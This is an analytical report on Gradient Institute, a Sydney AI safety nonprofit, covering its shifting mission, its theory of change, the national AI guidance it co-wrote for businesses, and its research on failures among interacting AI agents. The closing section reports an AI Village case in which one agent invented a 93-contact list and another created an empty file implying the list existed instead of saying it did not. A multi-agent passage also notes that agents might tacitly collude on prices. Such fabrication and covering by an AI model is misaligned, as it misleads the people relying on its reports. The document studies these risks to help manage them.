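# Gradient Institute: how its research, client work, policy advice and training are meant to change decisions about AI

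## What Gradient Institute says it is for, from 2018 to 2026

Gradient Institute is a small nonprofit research organisation in Sydney that works on what it now calls safe and responsible AI. Its staff study AI systems and their risks, advise companies and government agencies, write policy submissions and teach. CSIRO (2018), Australia's national science agency, announced the institute on 13 December 2018 together with the University of Sydney and the insurer IAG. CSIRO took part through Data61, its digital arm. The company dates from February 2019, according to the business-register data in Stoago's *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*. This is probably why some accounts give 2018 as the founding year and Gradient gives 2019.

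Bill Simpson-Young, the chief executive, and Tiberio Caetano, the chief scientist, have led the institute from the start. Simpson-Young came from Data61, where he ran a team of 100 engineers, data scientists and designers. Caetano, a machine-learning researcher, had co-founded Ambiata, which IAG bought in 2014. The institute had the equivalent of seven to nine full-time staff in each year from 2020 to 2023, according to the charity-register figures in CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD*, and it listed ten people on its website in 2026.

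With ten people, Gradient Institute can do little to AI directly, so its effect depends largely on whom it tries to influence and how. Its account of this has changed considerably since 2018.

### Four statements of purpose

CSIRO published the founding statement in its news release. The next statement comes from *Gradient Institute*, a page that MINT, a philosophy research group at the Australian National University, put up in about 2020. Sydney Business Insights' *Bill Simpson-Young* has nearly the same wording. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) introduced the institute to the Australian Government in new terms. The latest wording comes from Gradient Institute's home page in December 2026.

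| Date | Stated aim | What is to change | Main worry at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | a "world where all systems behave ethically" | AI systems | Bias learned from historical data | CSIRO |
| About 2020 | to "progress the research, design, development and adoption of ethical AI systems" | AI systems, and their uptake | Unfair automated decisions | MINT |
| July 2023 | to "build safety, ethics, accountability and transparency into AI systems" | AI systems | Dangerous abilities of the most capable models | McCalman and colleagues |
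| December 2026 | "helping society understand, steer and respond to AI"; "calibrated trust" | People who decide about AI | The most capable models, and AI agents built on them | Gradient Institute |

Gradient Institute's 2018 aim was an engineering one. Simpson-Young gave the example of a company that trains a recruitment system on its past hiring decisions. The system learns that people from some groups seldom got certain jobs, then marks down new applicants from those groups. He said developers could reduce such biases by "embedding ethics in the creation of AI". Gradient was to turn its research into open-source tools that businesses and governments could adapt, and IAG hoped to be an early user. The reporter called the overall goal "utopic" in iTnews' *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute*.

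People asked Gradient so often who decides the ethical stance that a system encodes that Lachlan McCalman, then its chief practitioner, wrote a post on the question, *Whose ethics?*, in March 2019. In a white paper that December, Gradient wrote that AI systems, unlike people, take into account only the objectives, data and constraints that their designers and operators give them. If so, the ethics of a system are in practice the choices of whoever sets its objectives, and an institute that wants ethical systems has to reach those people. By March 2022 Gradient had released software meant to let decision-makers balance a system's objectives without being experts in machine learning. Simpson-Young had already argued at the institute's launch that senior managers as well as programmers needed to understand the trade-offs, so the shift from systems to the people who decide about them was more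 gradual than it looks in the table.

Gradient's wording of about 2020 is more modest than its founding wording, promising progress in a field rather than a changed world. It also mentions adoption, which matters because ethical systems do no good if nobody uses them. Gradient's daily work was still on the systems themselves. Gradient Institute's *Turbocharging ethical AI in Australia* describes its share of the work in a partnership with the consultancy Ethical AI Advisory as consulting on the "evaluation, design, implementation and measurement of AI systems".

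By July 2023 "safety" came first in the list of things to build in. The rest of the sentence seems to be older. A November 2023 press release, which survives as Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023), has "safety" in its first line, but the standard paragraph about the institute at the end still has only "ethics, accountability and transparency". Gradient seems to have added the word to its existing description before rethinking the description.

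The 2026 wording reflects this rethinking. The aim is now for society to understand and steer AI, and the home page no longer uses "ethical" to describe what Gradient does. Gradient defines calibrated trust as trust in proportion to the evidence. It says too much trust creates risk and too little holds back what AI could do. By that standard, a manager who turns down a reliable system is as mistaken as one who relies on a bad system. The problem Gradient wants to correct has shifted from biased models in 2018 to mistaken ideas about models in 2026. Some of the older language remains on the website, in places such as Gradient Institute's *Our Team*, where the staff still want ethics to be "an integral part" of machine learning.

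Gradient's activities have changed much less than its aim. In 2018 the founders said Gradient would work through research, practice, policy advocacy, public awareness and training. In 2026 it lists research, advisory work, education and policy engagement. Only the advocacy has become slightly awkward, because Simpson-Young now places the institute "at a deliberate distance from lobbying" in a publication that includes the heading "Advocating for systems change".

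That publication, Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report*, also gives a new version of the founding. It says Gradient was formed so that people would make decisions about AI "with the clearest possible understanding of what is actually at stake". Simpson-Young adds that it "was built for this problem", meaning the gap between what AI can do and what decision-makers understand. Gradient Institute's *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* says the founding met a need for "independent, science-based clarity". None of these terms is in the 2018 announcement, which included public awareness and training, but as means to ethical systems. Judging Gradient by its 2018 purpose means asking whether automated decisions in Australia became fairer, while judging it by the restated purpose means asking whether the people in charge of those decisions came to know more and chose better.

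### Dating the move to frontier AI safety

Gradient's work is better evidence of when the change happened than its descriptions of itself. Its posts from 2019 to 2022 are overwhelmingly about fairness and automated decisions. In February 2020 its researchers published ways of measuring fairness when a system produces a quantity, such as a price, instead of a yes or no. Later that year it published a paper on which data insurers may legitimately use to set premiums, followed by fairness assessments for banks in Singapore and, in March 2022, a report on reducing the risks of automated decisions. The list has no posts between June 2022 and May 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

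When the posts resume, the subject is different. In Gradient Institute's *Regulators urged to monitor the AI power struggle closely for potential risks*, from 1 May 2023, Caetano argues that regilators have looked at algorithms and data but neglected computing power. He says larger models trained with more of it acquire new kinds of abilities, so regulators should watch anyone who uses vast amounts of it. The July submission and a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit followed within six months. Gradient also continued its earlier work, publishing a report on responsible AI practice in June 2023 with the National AI Centre, the government body that publishes AI guidance for business.

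On 9 November 2023 Gradient announced a donation for technical research on AI safety, then a new subject for the institute. The donor was Cadent, a technology studio that puts more than half of its profits into charities and projects. The money paid for one doctoral student to work for three months under the supervision of Gradient's researchers. The student was to investigate how people might misuse large language models to manipulate individuals for commercial, political or criminal ends, and to look for technical defences, with a paper due by the middle of 2024. Caetano justified the work by saying that AI systems had become "very powerful, but not as safe as they are powerful". The project was small, so the donation is better evidence of Gradient's direction than of the scale of its safety work. The topic was also fairly close to Gradient's earlier work, since in 2022 it had helped to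 examine the ethics of AI-driven marketing in financial services. In 2024 Gradient was among the supporters of the first Australian AI Safety Forum, and from 2025 its best-known research has been on the risks of AI agents that interact.

In the July 2023 submission, McCalman and colleagues came closest to explaining the change. They distinguished application risk from development risk. Application risk comes from using a system for a particular job. A bank's fraud detector may block honest customers, but the harm it can do is limited to that job, so existing banking and consumer laws can deal with it. Development risk is present in a model before anyone uses it. In the largest general-purpose models, abilities emerge as developers add computing power, rather than each being designed in. Nobody can predict which abilities will emerge, and tests before release may miss a dangerous one. McCalman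 and colleagues wrote that an "application-focused approach may not be sufficient" for these models.

They were advising a government on regulation and did not discuss their own research programme, but the argument applies to it. Nearly everything Gradient had done until then, from fairness measures to guidance on automated decisions, was work on applications. If part of the risk is in the model, a bank can do all of that work well and still be exposed to that risk. In *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) added an economic reason for urgency. They argued that developers can increase capability by buying more chips, whereas safety takes research, so capability tends to advance faster than safety.

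Gradient now presents its history as more continuous. *Tiberio Caetano*, his official Gradient Institute biography, describes ethics, safety and governance as one effort of the past decade. Caetano may well have had all three in mind, but Gradient's public work on the most capable models began in 2023.

### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead, step by step, to the result it wants. Gradient sets out its own in the *2025 Impact Report*. It starts from the problem that decision-makers' understanding of AI has fallen behind the abilities of the systems. Gradient believes this gap is widening, and that incentives, politics and competition make matters worse by pushing those people to decide quickly, often without independent analysis. It expects that harm to individuals, organisations and society will "inevitably" follow.

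Gradient sees two ways to prevent this. The first is to improve understanding of AI, so it does its own research, makes other people's frontier research accessible to decision-makers, teaches, and takes part in public debate. The second is to shape institutions, which it thinks should "require or incentivise" attention to the science of AI, so it helps design governance structures, writes practical guidance and tools, advises, and makes policy submissions. Gradient says decision-makers with both a strong understanding and suitable institutions around them are "more likely" to help society than to harm it, and that society can then enjoy the benefits of AI without "disproportionate risks".

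Gradient calls understanding a "necessary foundation" for good decisions but never says it is enough. It is confident that things will go badly without better analysis, but only hopes that they will go well with it. This caution is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute as a whole. If a well-informed board makes a reckless decision, Gradient can reply that the right institutions were missing. One can still check each link separately: whether people learned something, whether an institution changed, and whether a decision then came out differently.

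Of Gradient's four kinds of work, training aims to improve understanding and policy advice aims to change institutions. Research mainly serves understanding, though a company can also write a method for analysing the risks of interacting agents into its procedures. Client work is harder to place. Gradient puts "targeted advisory work" with institutional change, and helping a bank set up its AI governance surely belongs there, but advisers also spend much of their time explaining things, which serves understanding. Practical guidance fits less well with institutional change than Gradient suggests, because businesses can ignore it. It might become an incentive if customers, insurers or courts came to expect businesses to follow it.

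The theory's largest assumption, which Gradient does not argue for at length, is that bad decisions about AI come more from poor understanding than from incentives. Gradient mentions incentives mostly as a cause of haste. Its own summit paper describes a case that fits this assumption poorly. Caetano and Simpson-Young wrote there that the leading AI developers had direct insight into the most powerful models because they had built them, and warned that these companies might steer the summit to entrench their advantage and escape accountability. Caetano and Simpson-Young pressed for legal liability, which works on incentives. The assumption is more plausible for Gradient's usual audience. The manager of a charity gains nothing from a badly chosen AI tool, and would probably choose better if she knew more.

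Gradient cannot make rules, so it also has to assume that people will act on its advice. A department that has commissioned guidance has some reason to use it, but a submission to a public consultation is one among many. If the government later does what Gradient recommended, others may have recommended it too.

Location also affects which risks Australian decisions can reduce. In 2023, Caetano and Simpson-Young named seven companies that had frontier models or were working towards them, all of them American. McCalman and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that risks are "most effectively treated at their source", which for development risk means overseas. In a June 2026 brief, Gradient Institute described how this can affect access to models. Five days after Anthropic released its model Fable, a US government directive required the company to withdraw it from non-US nationals, and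 Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. Gradient warned Australian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure that a foreign government could cut off such access without notice, and told them to plan for it. Australians still decide which models to use, for what, and with what checks, so better decisions in Australia can reduce application risk. Their effect on development risk depends on whether Australia can influence other governments or the developers themselves. Caetano and Simpson-Young thought in 2023 that it could, as an honest broker with little commercial stake of its own.

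### Outputs and outcomes

Testing any of these links requires separating outputs from outcomes. An output is something an organisation produces, such as a report, a course or a submission. An outcome is what other people do differently because of it. Showing that an output caused a change is hard, because it requires some idea of what people would have done anyway.

Gradient uses the word "outcome" more loosely. In his letter for the *2025 Impact Report*, Simpson-Young lists as outcomes the official guidance for business, influence on government policy, "internationally impactful research" and new AI literacy programmes. The literacy programmes are outputs, and so is the research until somebody uses it. He says that together they demonstrate that the gap in understanding can be narrowed, but the headline figures do not establish that. They measure activity and reach: 45 education sessions,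 more than 4,500 people reached, four government submissions and over 27,000 "interactions" with guidance materials, a term Gradient leaves undefined. To show that the gap had narrowed, Gradient would need to know what some of those 4,500 people understood before and after it reached them.

Gradient reports that it shaped 80% of the Australian Government's AI guides for industry, a figure that comes closer to measuring an outcome than its others. According to a footnote in the PDF edition of Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report*, this is the share of guidelines issued for industry by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources between 2019 and 2025 that Gradient either co-wrote or influenced. It is fairly easy to check whether Gradient co-wrote a guide, but harder to check whether it influenced one. The footnote doesn't define influence or give the number of guides behind the percentage.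 Even a guide that Gradient co-wrote is an outcome only for the department, until someone at a business reads it and decides something differently as a result.

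## From client work and charity training to national guidance for business

The guidance that Gradient co-wrote for Australian businesses grew partly out of its work with charities. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave Gradient a grant to help Australian not-for-profits use AI responsibly. Qualifying organisations could get training, help with an AI strategy, and assessments of their AI systems for free, according to slides from a September webinar, Gradient Institute's *Socially Responsible AI For Australian NFPs* (2024).

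Gradient Institute reports that more than 350 people from over 140 not-for-profits attended eight webinars, though the programme summary on its website gives 138 organisations, some of them in New Zealand. Gradient also wrote three online modules: a primer on responsible use, one on working with large language models, and one on confidentiality, privacy and security. The primer takes about half an hour, according to Gradient Institute's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and charities can load it into their own training systems.

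On average, two or three people from each charity attended the webinars, so the webinars alone probably changed little about how whole organisations work. Gradient also advised a smaller group of charities individually, and three of them tried out its governance templates before it released them more widely. It says some charities, particularly those with in-depth support, "have already taken steps to embed responsible AI practices into their work". Its account of the programme includes no clearer evidence of results, and the charities that wanted in-depth help may have been the most likely to act anyway.

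The National AI Centre engaged Gradient in July 2025 to help write guidance for businesses across the country, and published it on 21 October. Gradient could work quickly partly because it already had templates for charities, which it says "formed the foundations" of some of the government's. The clearest example is the AI policy template, where Gradient Institute's *Education & Resources* lists the charity version as having "inspired" the Centre's. Reusing the charity material makes sense because small businesses, like small charities, have little money and often no technical staff. The National AI Centre's *AI Policy* (2025) gives businesses ready-made statements that they can edit and add their name to. The template excludes spreadsheet formulas and simple macros, so staff need not treat all software as AI.

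### What the guidance asks of a business

The government launched a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" in 2024. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, industry wanted "clearer, simpler and more actionable advice". The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condenses the ten guardrails into six practices. It comes in two versions: *Foundations*, a ten-page document for organisations new to AI, and *Implementation practices*, a much longer one for governance and technical specialists. *Foundations* suggests 13 steps for getting started and 17 for later.

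| Practice | How a business gets started |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Put a senior leader in charge of AI governance; write an AI policy |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Work out whom the systems may affect; give people a way to challenge decisions |
| Measure and manage risks | Screen AI systems and uses for risk |
| Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems; tell people when the business uses AI |
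| Test and monitor | Ask suppliers for proof of testing; test before use and monitor afterwards; extend data and security rules to AI |
| Maintain human control | Match human oversight to the stakes; make sure someone can override or shut down a system |

Most of the guidance concerns application risk. *Foundations* tells businesses to check each use separately, because drafting marketing emails with ChatGPT is different from assessing job applications with it. The longer version of the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) also warns about development risk in general-purpose systems. An ordinary business can do little about that risk beyond asking its supplier for evidence and limiting what the system may do.

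The National AI Centre's *Acknowledgements* credit Gradient and the Centre for *Foundations* and the templates. Gradient's share of the writing is less clear for the longer version, *Implementation practices*. The Centre wrote it from the 2024 standard after consultations with over 160 organisations, and thanked three of them in particular: Data61, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, and Gradient. A later credits page, the Centre's *Recognising our contributors*, names only Data61 and the Human Technology Institute for that version.

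Some update would probably have appeared without Gradient. In CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, Data61's privacy team describes a year of work on the update, which suggests the revision had begun before Gradient joined in July. Gradient's most likely contribution was to give small businesses a short version with templates to fill in, rather than only a shorter standard.

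### A restaurant's chatbot

The National AI Centre's *AI screening tool* (2025) consists of seven yes-or-no questions that a business answers before it commits to a new use of AI. According to the introduction, a system that decides customer complaints and handles refunds by itself needs close attention, while a chatbot that takes a restaurant's bookings needs less. Suppose the restaurant answers the questions for its chatbot, which runs on a general-purpose language model.

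| Question, in short | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it handle personal, sensitive or confidential information? | Yes | It takes names and phone numbers |
| Does it deal directly with users, with much freedom in how it responds? | Yes | It writes its own replies, and nobody reads them first |
| Does it act autonomously at scale, or would people find it hard to control? | No | It serves one restaurant, and staff can switch it off |
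| Does it make or support decisions about vulnerable people? | No | It only allocates tables |
| Does it work in a regulated area or have legal effects on individuals? | No | A booking has no such effect here |
| Would a wrong decision be hard to contest or reverse? | No | Staff can correct a booking |
| Can people easily adapt it to other purposes? | Yes | It runs on a general-purpose model |

A single "yes" means that the use may need more oversight, and the Centre recommends consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning. The chatbot gets three, so the tool flags the Centre's own example of a less important use along with the refund system. It cannot rank the two because it neither counts nor weighs the answers. Most modern chatbots will get a "yes" on the last question alone, since the Centre gives systems built on general-purpose language models as an example.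 A restaurant owner would spend only a few minutes thinking about this, but a large company could end up sending dozens of harmless tools to a committee, which the Centre wanted to prevent. Businesses may adapt the questions, but the National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026) keep the same seven.

If the owner goes ahead, they record the chatbot in a register. The National AI Centre's *AI systems register template* (2025) has twelve fields: the chatbot's name and version, the manager responsible for it, its status (a pilot, say), supplier, purpose, intended use, limitations and prohibited uses, foreseeable misuse, the data it handles, the date, the screening result and the people it affects. The template offers "normal", "elevated" and "unacceptable" as screening results, but the tool has no rule for telling the last two apart, so the owner has to judge. For this chatbot, "elevated"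 seems right.

The field for prohibited uses may do more good than the screening. To fill it in, the owner has to think about what customers will ask about besides bookings. Some will ask whether a dish contains nuts, and a language model might confidently give the wrong answer. The owner could then prohibit advice on allergies and have the chatbot pass such questions to staff, which would be a small outcome of the guidance.

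### Back into training

Gradient says business.gov.au has adopted the guidance as its official advice on AI, the Future Skills Organisation has built it into national AI training, and TAFE, the public system of vocational colleges, has started using it in teaching. Other sources support some of these claims more strongly than others.

A notice on business.gov.au, *New guidance helps Australian businesses adopt AI safely and responsibly*, directs businesses to the guidance and its templates. The guidance is now also on ai.gov.au, which the government launched in May 2026 as a "front door for AI", according to Lab Online's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use* (2026).

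The link to TAFE is looser. In the joint ministerial release *Future-ready workforce*, Ayres and Rishworth announced one million free places for online AI training through TAFE NSW. The National AI Centre describes three short courses: an introduction to AI, one on generative AI in business, and one on responsible AI, which "aligns with" the six practices. A course can align with guidance without teaching much of it, and one million is the number of places offered, not the number of people who finish.

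The Future Skills Organisation works on training for finance, technology and business jobs. It says its plans for 2026 include adding AI skills to the national training packages for business and IT. IT Brief Australia reported that the Centre's director, Lee Hickin, has endorsed the organisation's AI training project, which Microsoft supports. Gradient says the guidance itself is embedded in this training. Gradient contributes to the technical committee for the organisation's specialist AI project, so it is in a position to know, but it is also an interested party.

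Gradient developed the six practices partly from its work with charities, and the guidance has returned most directly to that sector, under the government's name. Infoxchange's *Responsible AI* (2026), a 20-minute course for staff and volunteers, turns the practices into everyday steps. Infoxchange, which runs a digital support hub for community organisations and has far more reach in the sector than Gradient, reduces them to one rule: the more an AI tool affects people, the more human supervision it needs. Worrall (2026) wrote in *Responsible AI for social impact*, a piece for the Centre, that the Centre was working with Infoxchange on such courses, a guide to buying AI and a tool to support decisions about it.

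Google.org also paid for Gradient's next step, an AI education programme for the general public that began in January 2026. The programme's first large product was Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026), dated 1 July. Gradient Institute's *Your July 2026 Gradient Brief* (2026) explains that Gradient wrote the guide because existing advice seemed to come from AI vendors, influencers with something to sell, or people who warned against AI without suggesting what to do differently.

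The guide, by Yaya Lu and Alistair Reid, covers where to start with AI, how to use it responsibly, how to avoid relying on it too much, and how to judge whether to believe what you see. For example, readers can test whether a chatbot is just agreeing with them by asking "Is it worth switching to a standing desk?" and then "Are standing desks overhyped?" If it says yes to both, it is agreeing with the way each question is framed. The guide also advises readers not to reject AI without trying it, which fits Gradient's idea of calibrated trust.

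The web edition of Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* tells readers to ask whether accuracy matters and whether they can easily check the AI's answer, and to be cautious unless both are true. This rule of thumb needs rewording because, taken literally, it calls for caution whenever accuracy does not matter, although the same page recommends AI for low-stakes tasks such as meal planning.

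Gradient says Google funded the programme but had no part in preparing the guide. The contents are consistent with that, as one of the first practical tips is how to remove the AI overview from a Google search.

### The earlier route into government, and a bank

Gradient's work had reached official guidance by a similar route before. In November 2020 it published a technical paper on algorithmic bias with the Australian Human Rights Commission, two consumer organisations and Data61. The paper explored how AI systems can treat people unfairly when they make decisions in areas from pricing to recruitment. In 2023 Gradient and the National AI Centre, then hosted by CSIRO, produced a report on putting Australia's AI ethics principles into practice. A year later the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for checking that their own AI systems are safe and responsible.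 Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* says the framework draws on the 2023 report and highlights the 2020 paper.

If so, research from Gradient's fairness years was still useful to officials well after the institute had turned to frontier AI safety. The 2023 report is weaker evidence of outside influence than the 2020 paper, because a government body helped release it, so governments were partly drawing on their own publication. But this framework may have more force than the guidance for business, because governments can instruct their own agencies to follow it, whereas a restaurant can ignore the six practices.

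The effects of client work are harder to trace. Gradient has worked directly with Commonwealth Bank since 2021 and lists the bank among the organisations that trust it. In 2025 the bank came second in a ranking of banks on responsible AI, but this cannot show that Gradient's advice worked. The ranking compares banks with one another at one time, and Commonwealth Bank also has its own staff and other advisers. Assessing Gradient's effect would require knowing at least where the bank stood before 2021 and how similar banks without Gradient's help had changed since. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a bank that already takes responsible AI seriously is more likely to hire an institute like Gradient.

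### How far the guidance reaches

Gradient claims to have shaped 80% of the government's AI guides for industry, but not all of these cases clearly count towards that figure. *Foundations* clearly does, because Gradient co-wrote it. *Implementation practices* presumably counts as a guide that Gradient influenced, although Gradient is missing from the Centre's later credits. The 2023 ethics report may not count, because the figure covers guides from the department and the Centre was still at CSIRO then.

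The period starts in 2019. In June of that year, according to its own list of policy work, Gradient Institute made a submission on the discussion paper for Australia's AI ethics framework. If a submission counts as influence, the figure partly measures how often Gradient took part in consultations. It also gives every guide the same weight, regardless of how many businesses use it.

Gradient says it reached 4,500 people in 2025. If they all attended its 45 education sessions, the average audience was about 100, which suggests that most sessions were talks. A talk seldom changes what an organisation does the way months of advice can.

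Gradient says "many organisations" have adopted the practices and templates directly, but gives no number. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* that its use of AI aligns with its own guidance.

The 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey from just before the guidance came out, found that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had implemented responsible practices, according to the law firm Maddocks' *Quick tips and helpful tricks* (2025). Most respondents already accepted the principles, which casts some doubt on the theory that poor understanding is the main obstacle. They may not have known how to apply the principles, in which case templates should help, or they may have had no strong reason to spend the time. Repeating the survey could show whether the 29% has risen, but crediting the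 guidance would also require comparing businesses that used it with similar ones that had not.

Maddocks points to the second possibility. Its lawyers write that businesses may be tempted to skip risk assessments without strict legal obligations and clear consequences. They still advise doing them, because adding compliance later is harder. The temptation is greatest where AI could do the most harm. The restaurant owner loses customers if the chatbot misleads them, so she has her own reason to be careful. But a lender whose model wrongly turns down good applicants from one group may hardly notice the lost business, and the applicants may never learn why they were rejected.

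The best defence of voluntary guidance is that it works alongside existing law. *Implementation practices* matches AI risks with laws that may already apply, including directors' duties, privacy law, negligence and the consumer law against misleading conduct. A business that follows the six practices is more likely to stay within these laws. One that ignores them might find it harder to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. This gives the guidance some indirect force, but only if someone discovers the harm and can afford to sue, or if a regulator acts.

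The government has kept the guidance central to its approach but has started to add to it. In its reply to a Senate committee on AI, the Australian Government (2026) said it was "shaping the conditions under which AI is deployed" and pointed to the National AI Plan of December 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced Australian Standards for AI, an Office of AI in his own department, and five priorities for consumer safety, including privacy, a duty of care and automated decisions. Gradient welcomed the priorities but noted that work on some had been under way for years. The standards concern large data centres and AI training, and Sibenco, a legal and advisory firm, concluded that the announcement does not yet create comprehensive rules for developers, deployers or high-risk uses. For most businesses, the six practices are still the main official advice on governing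 AI, and following them is optional.

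## Research on the risks of interacting AI agents

Gradient's best-known research explains why checking each use of AI separately, as the government's guidance tells businesses to do, may not be enough. Companies have begun to use AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal that people have set. Several agents that coordinate with or adapt to one another form a multi-agent system, which can fail even if every agent in it has passed its own tests.

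The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned two reports from Gradient on the risks of interacting AI agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that a single organisation controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations. The department released the 2026 report as the first publication of the new Australian AI Safety Institute.

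### Why safe agents can fail together

Reid and colleagues argued in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". An agent usually sees only part of the task and is bad at judging whether another agent's work is right. It also changes its behaviour in response to other agents, so testing it alone leaves out many of the situations it will face.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses two simple programs to prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. The first program never requests anything dangerous, but it can send the second a number. The second always stops harmlessly when it runs alone, but a message from the first can make it do something dangerous. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are among the agents that businesses use. The paper also treats a group of agents as one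 larger agent, so its main result, that agent safety cannot be verified, applies to groups too. Testing a whole group can reveal failures that separate tests miss, but it cannot prove the group safe.

Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes, or ways in which a group of agents can go wrong. Their examples are all hypothetical.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an error and the others build on it | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials, overtime and trucks to match |
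| Communication failure | One agent misunderstands another | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable"; a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents with similar models have the same blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents with one underlying model all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents agree with one another instead of checking | A panel of planning agents falls in line behind the first one's enthusiasm for social media |
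| Deficient theory of mind | An agent does not allow for what the others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% and kills the demand |
| Mixed-motive dynamics | Agents have goals that conflict | One agent tries to keep products in stock, another to keep cash free, and each works against the other |

Some of these failures are hard to tell apart by observing the agents. Monoculture and conformity both produce agents that agree on a wrong answer, but agents with the same model may share the error before they communicate, while conformity requires them to see one another's answers. Hiding the answers therefore does not correct an error that agents share because they use the same model. The catalogue of failures is still changing, and by 2026 Reid and colleagues had reclassified monoculture and conformity as conditions that lead to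 a single failure, false consensus.

The 2026 report gives an office example of a communication failure between agents. A contractor asks the company's chatbot to book a flight to Sydney for a conference and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, but another agent makes bookings, so it passes on the request in plain text. The text is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of ticket. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

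The chatbot had reported the request accurately, and the booking agent's guess would have suited most travellers, so testing each separately might have found little wrong. The remedy is a form with a field for each detail. When the booking agent finds the airport field empty, it stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor. Reid and colleagues concede that the first version may seem badly designed. The form helps only with details that somebody thought to include, so without a field for wheelchair access, the agents could make the same kind of mistake again.

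### Testing the group, and testing the test

The 2025 report covers only the early steps of risk management, identifying what could go wrong and analysing how likely it is. Reid and colleagues offer their methods as "a toolkit, not a prescription" and leave each organisation to decide whether a risk is acceptable and what to do about it.

The report recommends testing in four stages. The company with the travel agents might start with a simulation, in which the agents handle made-up requests. It would then run them in a sandbox, a realistic copy of the booking system in which no purchase goes through. A pilot would follow, perhaps for one team, with a person approving each booking. The company would let all its staff use the agents only after the pilot, and would keep monitoring them. Each stage exposes the company to a little more harm, and if the results of one stage contradict those of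 an earlier one, the company should find out why before going further. The report notes in a footnote that people who watch the agents closely during the pilot may correct coordination problems, which then appear only after those people step back.

Much of the report is about validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure and supports the decision that people base on it. A company might, for example, test how well its agents coordinate by counting the messages in which they express agreement. The travel agents would do well on this test because neither ever objected, so conformity bias would improve their score. Reid and colleagues also want companies to ask whether their test scenarios cover the cases that matter, whether good scores predict good results in use, whether behaviour in a simplified setting carries over to a real one, and what happens if they rely on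 a misleading test.

They suggest using a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If the agents fail in a share *p* of simulated runs, the company plans for a failure rate of *p* × *n*, where *n* is the safety factor. With a simulated rate of 2% and a factor of 5, it would plan for 10%. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less like real use, but choosing it is a matter of judgement.

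This rule is least helpful for rare failures, because if the simulation produces none, the estimate is zero whatever the safety factor. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate in the simulation could still be as high as about 3% after 100 independent runs without a failure. The company could get a more useful estimate by applying the safety factor to that figure. Reid and colleagues warn against treating an absence of failures as proof of safety. They recommend deliberately making conditions difficult, for instance by withholding information from one agent or adding one that malfunctions.

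### Who can act when agents belong to different organisations

The 2026 report sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that the interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The company in the travel example can change the form, rewrite the agents' instructions or switch them both off.

Under federated governance, several organisations use agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. For example, the company's booking agent might deal with an airline's agent under a contract. The company still controls its own agent, but it cannot inspect the airline's, and it needs the airline's agreement to change the format of the agents' messages. Once the airline's agent has accepted a booking, the company cannot reverse it alone. The two companies also have different interests, and in a market, agents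 that each pursue their own company's interests may learn to keep prices high without being instructed to collude.

In open environments, a company's agent interacts with unfamiliar agents on the internet, and no single authority governs them all. The company has two options, according to the summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). It can restrict its agent tightly, which makes the agent safer but less useful, or it can let the agent interact only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires shared infrastructure, such as registers of agents' identities, that is not yet widely available.

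With each successive tier, more of the remedies require changes to things the company does not own. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* describes them as moving "progressively beyond the deploying organisation's reach". This limits what Gradient can achieve by improving understanding. A well-informed manager who can keep her company's agents off the open internet still cannot create an identity register, so the higher tiers depend much more on the institutional half of Gradient's theory of change.

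Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. They also warn that a customer may send an agent to deal with a system meant for people, so an organisation can change tiers without choosing to. The restaurant whose chatbot takes bookings would change tiers as soon as a customer's AI assistant asked for a table. None of the seven questions in the government's screening tool is about other AI agents.

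### The contact list that never existed

The best real case in the 2026 report comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. One, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a made-up list of 93 contacts and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held 93 contacts, instead of replying that there was no list.

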